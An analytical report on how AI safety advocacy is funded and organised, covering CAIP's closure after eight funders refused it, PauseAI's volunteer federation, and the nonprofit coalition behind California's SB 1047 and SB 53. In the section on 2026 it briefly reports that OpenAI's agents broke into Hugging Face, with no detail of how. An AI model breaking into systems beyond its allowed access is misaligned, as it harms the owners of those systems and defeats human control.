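The foundations may also have been copying one another, so their eight refusals are weaker evidence against CAIP than they seem. Some told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding, and one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Suppose each of the eight had a 60 per cent chance of refusing. If they decided independently, the chance that all eight would refuse was under 2 per cent (0.6^8 ≈ 0.017). If they all relied on the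 same few people in Washington, it could be close to 60 per cent.

### The funders' reasons

Green-Lowe published several of the rejections, and the most informative is from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas and said CAIP's lobbying record was better than its own staff had first thought, though still not strong enough. It doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes". It also set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups because of their political sensitivity and less favourable tax treatment. It added that several other groups were doing great work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them.

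Longview Philanthropy wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that its donors had better options in AI policy. Macroscopic Ventures gave no reason. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker linked to effective altruism, one manager, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, doubted that political advocacy in general was promising. Another worried that CAIP was confusing the danger of human extinction with ordinary complaints about unreliable AI, and that it might become less frank to gain influence.

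This last complaint is almost the opposite of the usual theory that CAIP was too blunt for cautious donors. CAIP had chosen events on music and education to meet new congressional staff, and one funder saw such events as a sign of drift. A bolder message might have pleased him but lost CAIP some of its meetings.

The former employee thinks CAIP's worst mistake was hiring too quickly, which put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left the group short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about its direction, and two of the founding team left early. He at first blamed funders' reluctance to pay for advocacy, but while writing his account he spoke to several people who knew the funders, and they convinced him that CAIP's own failings mattered more than he had thought.

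Some forum readers suspected that Larsen's departure was decisive because donors had trusted him personally. Green-Lowe largely agreed, and thought this unfair to everyone who had stayed. In terms of exchange theory, CAIP's early donors had little to inspect, so they may have been paying for confidence in a particular founder, which they lost when he left. The dates fit this explanation only roughly, since Larsen left in spring 2024 and CAIP was still expanding at the end of the year. But grants last for months, so a donor who had lost confidence might not show it until renewal.

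Funders also had reason to think advocacy was riskier than research. A useless paper wastes money, but a clumsy campaign can make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, and Congress rarely repeals a law completely. A bad lobbyist might also use up the little time that congressional staff have for the subject. The former employee is more persuaded by the worry about clumsy campaigns than by the one about staff time. Bill Foster, a congressman who visited CAIP's exhibition of AI dangers, later attended other groups' events, so meeting one group may make a politician more willing to meet the next.

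The law does make a 501(c)(4) harder to fund, and the former employee estimates that it closes off about 38 per cent of American giving. CAIP was already setting up a partner charity in response. One donor had promised the charity money, but the tax authorities hadn't yet approved it. Donors therefore seem to have steered the group's legal form, though not its aims. The law can't be the main reason Open Philanthropy refused to fund CAIP, because Open Philanthropy had recommended a large gift to another 501(c)(4), Americans for Responsible Innovation.

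A commenter who works in government relations told Green-Lowe that coverage in outlets such as Politico had tied AI safety groups to their donors, which made giving to them riskier for well-known people. Forum readers also raised the donors' investments in AI companies as a possible reason for not funding CAIP, but Tallinn funded it despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

### Researchers judging lobbyists

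Green-Lowe's own explanation is that grantmakers fund the kind of work they know. He looked up the careers of staff at five AI safety funders and counted one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one:

1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

Using similar rules, he counted the equivalent of 19 researchers, or nearly four for every advocate. He had separately estimated that US work on AI policy has about three researchers for every advocate, and he thinks the first ratio explains the second.

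Researchers outnumber advocates however the five borderline cases are classified, but the ratio depends heavily on them. It is about two to one (16.5 to 7.5) if all five count as advocates, and almost nine to one if all five count as researchers.

The two ratios don't show that the staff's backgrounds caused the grants. A donor who already prefers research will hire people who understand it, so both ratios could result from that preference. A better test would compare a funder's grants before and after it hired people with political experience. Open Philanthropy hired one such person in April 2025, just after it rejected CAIP, so its grants to lobbying groups would be worth comparing in this way.

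Green-Lowe also complained that no funder would tell him what counted as success. He wanted written scoring rules like those he had used when he helped counties award grants to homeless shelters. Under those rules, shelters earned points for results such as providing as many apartments as they had promised. One grantmaker objected that an advocacy group scored on its meetings would hold many pointless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could score the quality of the meetings too.

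Lobbying is harder to score than shelters because it aims at rare events. One funder told Green-Lowe that it estimated how much good a law would do and how close the group had brought it to passing. Suppose a modest law is worth 1 and a lobbying group raises its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, which makes the group's work worth 0.05. If an ambitious law is worth 50, another group can match that by raising its chance of passing by only 0.1 percentage points (50 × 0.001 = 0.05). Nobody can detect a change that small from two years of meetings. A fund manager suggested to Green-Lowe that grantmakers compare projects by how many millionths of a catastrophe they prevent per dollar, but later decided that these estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers would have to rely on best guesses.

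If so, funders have to judge the people instead. An ambitious group depends more on that judgement than a modest one, which may be able to point to a law that passed.

### How much money goes to lobbying?

The former employee estimated that about 2.5 per cent of AI safety money pays for direct advocacy, meaning the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4) groups do. He started with published grants, of which less than 2 per cent seemed to go to such work. He raised the figure because funders don't publish everything, and gave a range of 1 to 15 per cent. Someone who knew the field then suggested 1 to 10 per cent, with 2.5 per cent as the best guess. His guess for total spending was $800 million a year, within a range of $400 million to $2 billion, so

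0.025 × $800 million = $20 million

CAIP's budget would have been 8 per cent of that. But the ranges allow anything from $4 million (1 per cent of $400 million) to $300 million (15 per cent of $2 billion), and the 2.5 per cent figure comes from one person's impression.

Even a small amount of unpublished grant money could make the published share for lobbying almost useless, because funders have more reason to hide political grants than research grants. Some say they may not report political ones. Suppose funders publish $400 million in grants, of which $8 million, or 2 per cent, is for lobbying. If they also make $100 million in unpublished grants and half of that is for lobbying, the true share is $58 million out of $500 million, or 11.6 per cent.

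The $20 million estimate also depends on what counts as advocacy. Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes $2.32 million to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, filed under AI. That grant equals more than a tenth of the estimate, although it may cover several years and dangers other than AI. MIRI and FLI together spent $9.6 million on outreach and media in 2025, which was advocacy in the ordinary sense, although most of it wasn't lobbying.

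The total of $800 million also looks high for donors' money. The *AI safety funder bulletin* suggests about $555 million in 2025. If lobbying got $20 million, its share of that smaller total was 3.6 per cent. Donors probably did spend far more on research than on lobbying in 2025, but the exact share is uncertain.

The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is about $1.78 billion. Its figures are broken down by funder, so they can't show whether lobbying's share has changed. At 2.5 per cent, lobbying would get about $45 million, not counting the money now going into elections.

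The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the funder most willing to take a chance on CAIP, accounts for a shrinking share of the field's funding. It gave about 6 per cent of the 2025 total, and the bulletin forecasts less than 2 per cent in 2026. Granted AI (2026), a grants directory, lists the fund's main round this year at $14 million to $28 million, with smaller rounds on particular themes. The main round's results are due this autumn. A group that relies on one enthusiastic recommender among several now has access to a smaller share of the field's money, unless the larger funders start to work in the same way.

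### Better managers or safer demands?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbied Congress at the same time as CAIP and attracted larger grants. It aims to be the one place in Washington where officials can get help with any question about AI. It works on present harms as well as catastrophic ones, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. According to the former employee, ARI has the biggest team in the field, which includes its own researchers and has long experience of ordinary policymaking. Green-Lowe wrote that ARI's brand had come to include support for moderate bills, such as those giving more money to the federal institute that writes voluntary AI standards. CAIP also endorsed such bills but put most of its effort into compulsory rules.

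Donors who preferred ARI may have wanted experienced managers, moderate demands or both. ARI had more of each, so any of these motives could explain their choice. A broad agenda also gives a group more chances to show a donor a result within a year.

CAIP's last year is more informative than the comparison, because the group was becoming both more skilled and more moderate when the money stopped. By early 2025 it had three people in government relations, each with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill, and in April it made its bill more acceptable to Republicans. If funders had simply been rewarding skill and moderation, its income should have held up. Perhaps they were relying on a reputation that was a year out of date. Or perhaps CAIP's competitors had improved faster, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe. Some donors also told him that they no longer thought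 politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, in which case CAIP's quality hardly mattered.

Open Philanthropy also turned down a senior director at the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, who wanted to start a communications project on AI safety. He had worked in public advocacy for over 15 years, which suggests that experience wasn't enough. But he got no detailed explanation either, and his plan may have had faults.

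Experienced groups with frank messages and inexperienced groups with moderate ones would be a better test of why CAIP ran out of grants. The AI Policy Network is one candidate. Mark Beall, who spent over a decade in the Defense Department, leads its lobbying, and the group talks openly about superintelligence and loss of control, though it asks for laws that could realistically pass. In 2025 it was still looking for money. If experienced, frank groups keep struggling while inexperienced, moderate ones do well, donors are probably choosing groups by their positions. If experienced groups do well whatever they ask for, CAIP's management is the better explanation.

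Funders could also settle much of this from their own records, if they scored each applicant's political skill separately from the ambition of its demands before deciding on the grant. They could give reviewers two versions of one application, identical except that one asks for compulsory audits and the other for voluntary standards. A lower score for the first version would reflect the position, though a reviewer might dislike compulsory audits only because Congress is unlikely to pass them.

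Some independent donors hold different views from the large funders. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), by a donor who compared AI policy groups, concluded that lobbying for laws to slow or pause AI was the most promising work. Donors like this could fund a group that the large funders reject for its positions, but together they would need to give over a million dollars a year.

### No clear successor

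In the last of his seven posts, Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP could no longer pay anyone and had stopped work. He kept the corporation and its website open and offered to come back if funding became available. Later in 2025 the former employee wrote that, to his knowledge, no lobbying group was still developing a detailed bill as ambitious as CAIP's. Several people had told him they would like to see a "CAIP 2.0". He had compiled CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start one, and he was setting aside some of his own donations to help.

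No such group has clearly emerged since. The AI Policy Network does some of the same lobbying, and other groups have taken up narrower bills or state-level work. A founder who wanted to try again could start with CAIP's files and draft law, but would have to apply to mostly the same funders.

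## PauseAI: an AI safety group built on volunteers

A group that can't get large grants can ask people for their time instead. PauseAI, a network of campaign groups, has relied on volunteers since 2023. It wants a binding treaty to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to control it. Volunteers hand out its leaflets, lobby politicians and run most of its local groups. But it has a small paid staff, and in mid-2026 it had only enough money for about four more months.

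### From a chat server to a federation

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI on Discord, an online chat service. Only a handful of people came to its first protest in May 2023. Volunteers then set up groups in their own countries, often alone at first. This history comes from *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for donations by da Rui and Fournes from about June 2026. Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer, worked unpaid for PauseAI for two years, mostly building its French branch. He now runs the international body, PauseAI Global.

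In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps each new local group plan its first event, travels to its city and hands out leaflets with the members. The group then joins a monthly call with the other local groups. The German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament, and the British branch persuaded 60 policymakers to sign an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. Supporters in several countries can use an online tool to email their representatives in under a minute.

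PauseAI US is a separate legal entity, and its founder, Holly Elmore, sets its strategy. On its fundraising page, PauseAI US said PauseAI Global should ideally be an "incubator" for national groups, which do more of the campaigning. PauseAI US's local leaders are unpaid and work five to ten hours a week, according to one of its recruitment notices. The group reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails so far.

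Volunteers also help PauseAI US work within the legal limits on lobbying by 501(c)(3) charities. One fundraiser brought in $100,000, more than a third of what the group needed for 2025, so its budget was under $300,000. A charity that spends $300,000 and chooses the numerical limit may spend up to $60,000 on lobbying. That limit applies to money, so an unpaid volunteer who talks to her representative doesn't use any of it up.

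### Who counts as a member?

PauseAI's published figures measure very different levels of commitment. The counts of chat members and active volunteers come from an undated PauseAI roadmap and are probably a few years old. The September figure comes from Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report. The rest come from da Rui and Fournes's appeal or the comments below it.

| What the figure counts | Number | Date |
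|---|---|---|
| Members of the Discord server | Over 2,000 | Undated |
| Active volunteers | Over 100 | Undated |
| People applying to volunteer | About 200 a month | Mid-2026 |
| People signing up to volunteer | 681 in one week | September 2026 |
| Dues-paying members of PauseAI France | Over 100 | Mid-2026 |
| Employees of PauseAI US | 3 | Mid-2026 |

PauseAI Global also pays a chief executive, directors for organising and communications, and several country organisers. It has not published a total of dues-paying members across the federation. PauseAI France is the first branch to support itself and has staff on its own payroll, but 100 members probably can't fund that payroll alone. Each would have to give €400 a year to cover one salary of €40,000.

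### What volunteers get

One volunteer, a software developer, wrote below the appeal that he had never met anyone in person who was worried about AGI until PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026. He had a wonderful time, quit his job and has volunteered full-time since March. He thinks he couldn't get a job in AI safety, but at PauseAI he can organise events and contact politicians. An Australian maths teacher with no political connections now meets members of parliament. Another Australian spent six hours on a first email to a politician and did badly at the first meeting. New volunteers in Australia can now use sample emails and bring an experienced colleague to meetings.

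These people were commenting on their own group's appeal for money, so they are likely to be happier with the group than the average recruit. Still, they describe gaining company, training, some status and the satisfaction of acting on a belief. These are selective incentives, unlike MIRI's essays, which anyone can read for free. Someone who stays at home would benefit just as much from a treaty, but wouldn't make the friends or learn to lobby.

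Friends may influence whether people join a campaign more than belief in its cause does. Da Rui and Fournes cite sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends among the participants and earlier experience of organising.

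PauseAI also offers a few volunteers money. It set out to raise €21,000 to pay at least ten of them €175 a month during 2026. For someone who works ten hours a week, that comes to about €4 an hour, which may cover expenses but can't be the main reason to volunteer.

These benefits solve the free-rider problem much better for volunteering than for donations. A volunteer who gives up a Saturday gets to spend it with friends, while someone who donates $20 gets only a receipt. This may be why PauseAI can attract 200 applicants a month and still run short of cash.

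### When the company leaves

Because volunteers come partly for one another, a group can collapse quickly. Suppose eight people meet one evening a week, and each would otherwise put a value of $20 on staying at home. Each gets $5 of satisfaction from helping the cause and $3 of enjoyment from every other person who comes. With all eight there, the evening is worth

5 + (7 × 3) = $26

to each of them, so they all come. If three move away, it is worth only 5 + (4 × 3) = $17 to each of the other five, and they stop coming too. If a stalled campaign takes away the $5 instead, the eight still get $21 each and keep meeting, but the loss of one person is then enough to end the group. Da Rui and Fournes report that some early groups did close because one or two main volunteers became busy or moved.

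Disagreement about tactics can have the same effect. Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and bonded over their interest in civil resistance. PauseAI's leaders wouldn't allow illegal protests, so the two founded Stop AI in 2024. Its members have since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI lost two very committed activists, but it avoided responsibility for what their group did. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI announced in late 2025 that one of its senior members had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague.

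Members also disagree about the group's purpose. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in human extinction than in other complaints about AI. The leaders there try to bring every conversation with politicians back to extinction. In London, a participant in a February 2026 march complained that PauseAI's speaker hadn't mentioned extinction. A campaign about jobs may attract more people, but it is less satisfying to those who joined to prevent a catastrophe.

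### Who decides

Volunteers do most of PauseAI's work but have no vote on its strategy. It is a Dutch foundation, which by law has no members. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists an unpaid board of three, chaired by Meindertsma, that manages the money. The chief executive reports to the board. PauseAI describes no procedure for volunteers to remove the board or the chief executive.

Until the end of 2025, a leadership team of about 20 people shaped PauseAI's direction, and different members came to different meetings. A few paid executives have replaced it. PauseAI can invite senior volunteers to join an Advisory Council, whose members may argue against a plan but must respect the executives' decision, a rule PauseAI calls "disagree and commit". Michels would have recognised this move from busy volunteers to full-time officials. But Fournes had been a volunteer himself, so PauseAI didn't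 have to hire outsiders who cared less about the cause.

Local groups have more freedom. They must adopt the federation's charter, public positions and code of conduct, and they pass important press requests upwards, but they decide almost everything else. PauseAI Global controls them mainly through its name, which each branch uses under a licence that Global can revoke. Global is also taking ownership of the branches' web domains and social media accounts. A branch that left over a disagreement about strategy could keep its volunteers, but it would have to reach them again under another name.

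Global's funding gives it further influence over some branches. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Global could fund the British branch only until the end of June 2026. The branch needs at least £100,000 a year and had no funding after that date. PauseAI France has its own income, so it can disagree with Global more openly.

The shared name creates problems that Global's rules don't seem to solve. One critic wrote below the appeal that Elmore had made cruel personal attacks on him and others online, and that he wouldn't give to either organisation while both used the name. He said both had refused his request to oppose the attacks. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts, liked much of what he found and considered donating to PauseAI US. Elmore's posts may therefore drive a donor away from PauseAI Global while attracting another to PauseAI US.

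### Who pays the staff

PauseAI has raised and spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year. Its volunteers' labour is probably worth more than that. If 100 volunteers each work five hours a week for 50 weeks a year, their time is worth $500,000 at $20 an hour. But the cash pays the people who set the strategy, and much of it seems to come from a few large gifts. Da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing."

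In a reply to a volunteer, Fournes wrote that one new donation would probably keep PauseAI going for two more months. PauseAI says it needs at least $300,000 a year to keep its executives, so the gift may have been around $50,000. He didn't name the donor, and PauseAI's publications don't make clear who its largest donors are. If the money ran out, he planned to return to a volunteer-run structure.

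This plan gives PauseAI an advantage over CAIP, which closed when its grants stopped. A donor who leaves can end the jobs of PauseAI's executives but not the organisation itself. The executives may still listen carefully to donors to keep those jobs.

Elmore described a different position at PauseAI US in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, an older appeal to forum users. She wrote that her group had no big funders and that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund it "for political reasons". Other protest groups rely on rich supporters. Pull the Plug, a British group with about 300 members that disrupts industry events, has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry.

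### Do volunteers make a group bolder?

PauseAI demands more than the audits and licences that CAIP lobbied for. Its reliance on volunteers might explain the difference, because a group that doesn't need large grants can demand what large donors dislike. Or the demand may attract volunteers who already want a pause.

The order of events supports the second explanation. PauseAI had its name and demand before it had volunteers, so the volunteers can't have pushed it into asking for a pause. Its newer recruits seem more likely to shift its focus to jobs and data centres, and the charter is partly meant to prevent that.

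Other groups' demands also suggest that a group can make bold demands without volunteers. MIRI makes a similar demand with large donors' money and no volunteer movement. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek version of an AFP report, reports that in May 2026 MIRI proposed an international agreement modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. FLI, which is funded largely by Buterin's gift, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI. Humans in Control, a volunteer group that started in January 2026, has a milder public message. It puts company liability and "AI safeguards" first, although its eventual aim is an international agreement not to build uncontrollable AI.

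Volunteers may still have kept PauseAI's demand alive, since the group could hardly have campaigned in 17 countries with paid staff on under $200,000 a year. Relying on volunteers also affects the form the demand takes. Da Rui and Fournes say they would give up the pause for a better instrument, but they argue that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies. A volunteer outside a railway station needs a shorter message than CAIP's lobbyists, who could explain thresholds for chip sales to a congressional aide.

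PauseAI's protests are legal and peaceful, so its tactics are closer to those of the grant-funded groups than to Stop AI's. It expects groups such as ControlAI, whose budget is roughly ten times as big, to brief politicians in detail while PauseAI shows them that voters care. If PauseAI ever gets a large grant, its next few years will be a better test of whether relying on volunteers is what lets it demand a pause. If it keeps that demand while half its budget comes from one foundation, volunteers probably weren't what made the demand possible.

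### The summer and autumn of 2026

Truman thought that people organise when something upsets their lives, and two events in 2026 come close to testing this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that his post had over 170 million views. *Go mobilize*, an earlier study of protests against genetically modified crops, had found that such "trigger events" quickly changed public opinion. It listed as a key uncertainty whether AI would have any trigger events.

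PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose from about 50 a week to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident, then to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Truman's theory predicts a rise like this, while Olson's does not obviously explain it. But PauseAI was also organising protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so its own efforts may have caused some of the increase.

Olson's argument is about contributions that take time or money, and signing up takes almost none of either. On PauseAI's old figures, about one in 20 members of its chat server was an active volunteer. If the same proportion of the 681 became active, PauseAI would gain about 34 active volunteers from that week. Before the summer, newcomers were already arriving faster than it could take them in, and in September Fournes wrote that it was still short of capacity. More alarm about AI can't fix that shortage unless PauseAI also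 has more people to train recruits.

Protests are a better measure because attending one takes up a day. About 300 people joined the London march in February 2026, up from a few dozen the summer before, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. That growth came before either event. A second march in November drew "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. PauseAI UK has imagined its protests doubling in size every seven months, which would have meant about 730 people by November. "Hundreds" could mean that many, or fewer than in February.

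Turnout in San Francisco fell. Stop the AI Race, a separate group, drew about 400 people there on July 11, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), days before the Hugging Face incident became public. In November it drew about 150. The group had announced protests in about 20 cities for the same occasion, but those are unlikely to have reduced turnout in San Francisco.

Public opinion shifted much more than protest attendance. The pollster David Shor, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. In another poll cited in the same newsletter, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted AI development to slow down or stop, so almost all the people who agreed with the protesters did not join them, as Olson would have expected.

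People seem to have organised better around a more local grievance. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity about 100 years old, grew from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Its supporters face an immediate, visible threat near their homes, and they could join an existing organisation.

There are no public figures on how PauseAI's income or dues-paying membership changed after September. The donation Fournes mentioned followed the June appeal, so it isn't good evidence of a response to the later events. On November 25, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded Humans in Control and has an interest in saying so, but such groups were still asking for money and volunteers two months after the record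 week for sign-ups.

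## The sponsors of California's AI safety bills: a coalition with different donors

A group with few staff can share the work with other groups. In 2024 and 2025, several nonprofits helped Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, get two AI safety bills through the California legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, and signed the second, SB 53. Only some of the nonprofits relied on the usual AI safety donors, so the bills help to show whether a coalition needs a common donor.

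### Why groups join coalitions

The political scientist Kevin Hula based *Lobbying Together* (1999) on 130 interviews with lobbyists and group leaders in transport, education and civil rights. Core members of a coalition want the policy itself and do most of the work. Others join for narrower reasons, such as getting early information, gaining a reputation for being on the right side, or having a chance to amend the proposal while its backers still need allies.

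Olson's free-rider problem applies to organisations as well as farmers. Suppose three groups would each pay up to $600,000 to see a bill become law, and $100,000 of staff time from any one of them would raise the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The work is worth $60,000 to each group and $180,000 to all three, but whoever does it pays $100,000, so each group would like another to do it.

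A good reputation can change this. If being known as a hard-working ally is worth R to a group, and s is the chance that its allies notice the work, the group will do it when

0.10 × $600,000 + s × R > $100,000

With R at $50,000, s has to be above 0.8, so reputation helps only if allies can easily see who is working. In *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances* (1998), Marie Hojnacki tested this idea on coalitions in five policy disputes. She found that groups were less likely to free ride when they coordinated their lobbying and dealt with their partners often.

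A common donor might help in a similar way, because it gives groups another reason to stay on good terms. Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, counted shared funding among the ties that could make groups work harder for a coalition, along with earlier alliances and contacts with the same politicians. Their study of American health lobbies found some support for this, but the result depended on how they set up the statistical model. They found more consistently that groups contributed more to coalitions whose members had ties to both parties.

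Coalitions can form without a donor to bring them together. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025), a review of 80 articles, concluded that groups are more likely to join forces on prominent, disputed issues and when a third party brokers between them. For the California bills, Wiener is the obvious candidate for broker.

### What each sponsor brought to SB 1047

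In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that helps develop and promote it. Official public analyses list the sponsors but don't show how much work each did.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to assess the models' risks and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Developers could also have been liable for a catastrophe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

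The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which the researcher Dan Hendrycks runs. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill, supposes that the Center supplied technical expertise. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Center, but that doesn't show who paid for the Action Fund's lobbying.

Encode Justice, now called Encode, began as a group of teenagers who wanted young people to have a say over AI. After four years it claimed about a thousand young supporters around the world, although by 2025 it had only three paid staff. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose money came mostly from Buterin, has supported it. Encode also found allies with little connection to AI safety. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Astral Codex Ten, credits it with recruiting over a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA,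 the actors' union.

Economic Security California Action belongs to the Economic Security Project, a progressive organisation that Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, helped start in 2016 to promote guaranteed incomes. Hughes's old business connection with Moskovitz, another Facebook co-founder, isn't evidence of a joint plan. The group brought its own proposal, CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford to train large models. Astral Codex Ten says somebody "apparently" made a deal to combine this with the safety rules. In Hula's terms, the group both helped lead the coalition and got to amend the proposal.

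The sponsors promoted the same bill for different reasons. Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California Action, said in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that the bill would hold big technology companies to account for their "unchecked power". Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told KQED that people could support it without believing that an AI might wake up and kill everyone.

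### Allies with other people's money

SAG-AFTRA lives mainly on its members' dues, so no AI safety donor could have wiped out its budget by withdrawing. Its letter to Newsom suggested it was mostly worried about companies copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. According to Ball, some actors who supported the bill dismissed the risk of catastrophe altogether. They may have wanted to help pass any law that restrained AI, or to build goodwill for the next bill about actors.

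Elon Musk and his company xAI endorsed SB 1047, while OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Anthropic had reservations about an early version and became more favourable after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and made it harder for the attorney general to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic was using its possible support to bargain over the text, as Hula's theory predicts, and didn't need to pay the sponsors to do so.

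A group can also lose its distinct identity by joining with allies, a concern that Hojnacki included in her model in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*. After the veto, Ball warned the AI safety movement that joining with unions and campaigners against disinformation could make it just another left-wing cause. Astral Codex Ten replied that coalitions don't require full agreement and that the movement should accept whichever side offered the better deal. Both could be right, because a broader coalition may win more votes for the next bill but drive away Republicans, or donors who like technology and only want it to be safer.

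### From liability to publication

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that rules for only the largest models could give people false confidence about smaller ones. Many supporters didn't believe this was his real reason. The investor Ron Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election, and Astral Codex Ten speculated that the veto was a way to repay him and other rich allies in the technology industry.

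Wiener introduced a much smaller bill, SB 53, in 2025. That spring, it would only have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and started the planning for CalCompute. After the veto, Newsom had appointed a group of experts, who recommended more transparency. Wiener then expanded the bill in July. The table compares the versions.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, spring 2025 | SB 53, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
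| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Same as in spring |
| Main duties on developers | Assess risks and withhold unreasonably dangerous models | Protect whistleblowers | Also publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
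| Result | Newsom vetoed it | Senate passed it 37–0 | Newsom signed it |

The Senate voted unanimously for the small version, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the final law. The July version was stronger, but it still left out liability, the most disputed part of SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that Wiener ended one announcement of the changes with the words "No liability." Companies would instead face fines for breaking the reporting rules.

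The sponsors gave up more before the final votes. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, though the state would get confidential summaries. The bill also stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for the most advanced models. Anthropic, unions and many civil society groups supported the bill.

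It probably made sense for the sponsors to accept a weaker law. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave SB 1047 a 33 per cent chance. Suppose the sponsors thought that an equally strong bill would have the same chance in 2025, and that Newsom would sign a weaker one with a probability of 90 per cent. The weaker bill was then the better bet if they valued it at more than

0.33 / 0.90 ≈ 0.37

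of the stronger one. They could also ask for more later, and the Secure AI Project did. Tom Steyer's campaign, in *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, quotes its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, praising Steyer's commitment to mandatory safety tests and minimum standards. So the group's milder demands in 2025 seem to have reflected what Newsom would sign more than what the group wanted.

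### Did the donors assemble the coalition?

Wiener was interested in AI before SB 1047 existed. The New York Times, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, reported that in 2023 he attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology. The blog's author adds that his own former girlfriend once explained AI risk to a state senator at somebody's request. That story comes from a friendly source, but it fits the newspaper's account. People in the AI safety community seem to have persuaded Wiener, who then had the power to decide which groups' ideas went into the bill.

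The provisions that survived are better evidence of how much influence donors had. CalCompute, the idea of the sponsor with the weakest known ties to AI safety donors, stayed in every version, including the small bill of early 2025, while liability disappeared. If those donors had directed the coalition, one would expect it to give up CalCompute first and fight hardest for the rules on catastrophes. CalCompute may also have survived because it was popular and the bill only set up a body to plan it, so its survival doesn't show that its sponsor was the strongest. But it does suggest that the coalition didn't simply do what AI safety donors wanted.

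Like the sponsors, the supporters did not all rely on the same donors. SB 53's supporters included Common Sense Media, which campaigns to protect children online, and TechEquity Action, which works on technology companies' effects on workers and housing. Each had its own cause and sources of money. Some other supporters did share donors with the sponsors. FLI has funded both The Future Society, which endorsed SB 1047, and Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. But endorsing a bill takes little effort, and The Future Society might well have endorsed this one without FLI's money.

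The sponsors had closer links through their staff. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund didn't sponsor SB 53, but Calvin had moved from there to Encode, which did. Beckstead writes in *About Me* that he was policy lead at the Center for AI Safety before founding the Secure AI Project. This experience would have helped the new coalition start quickly, because some of its people already knew the subject, Wiener's office and one another.

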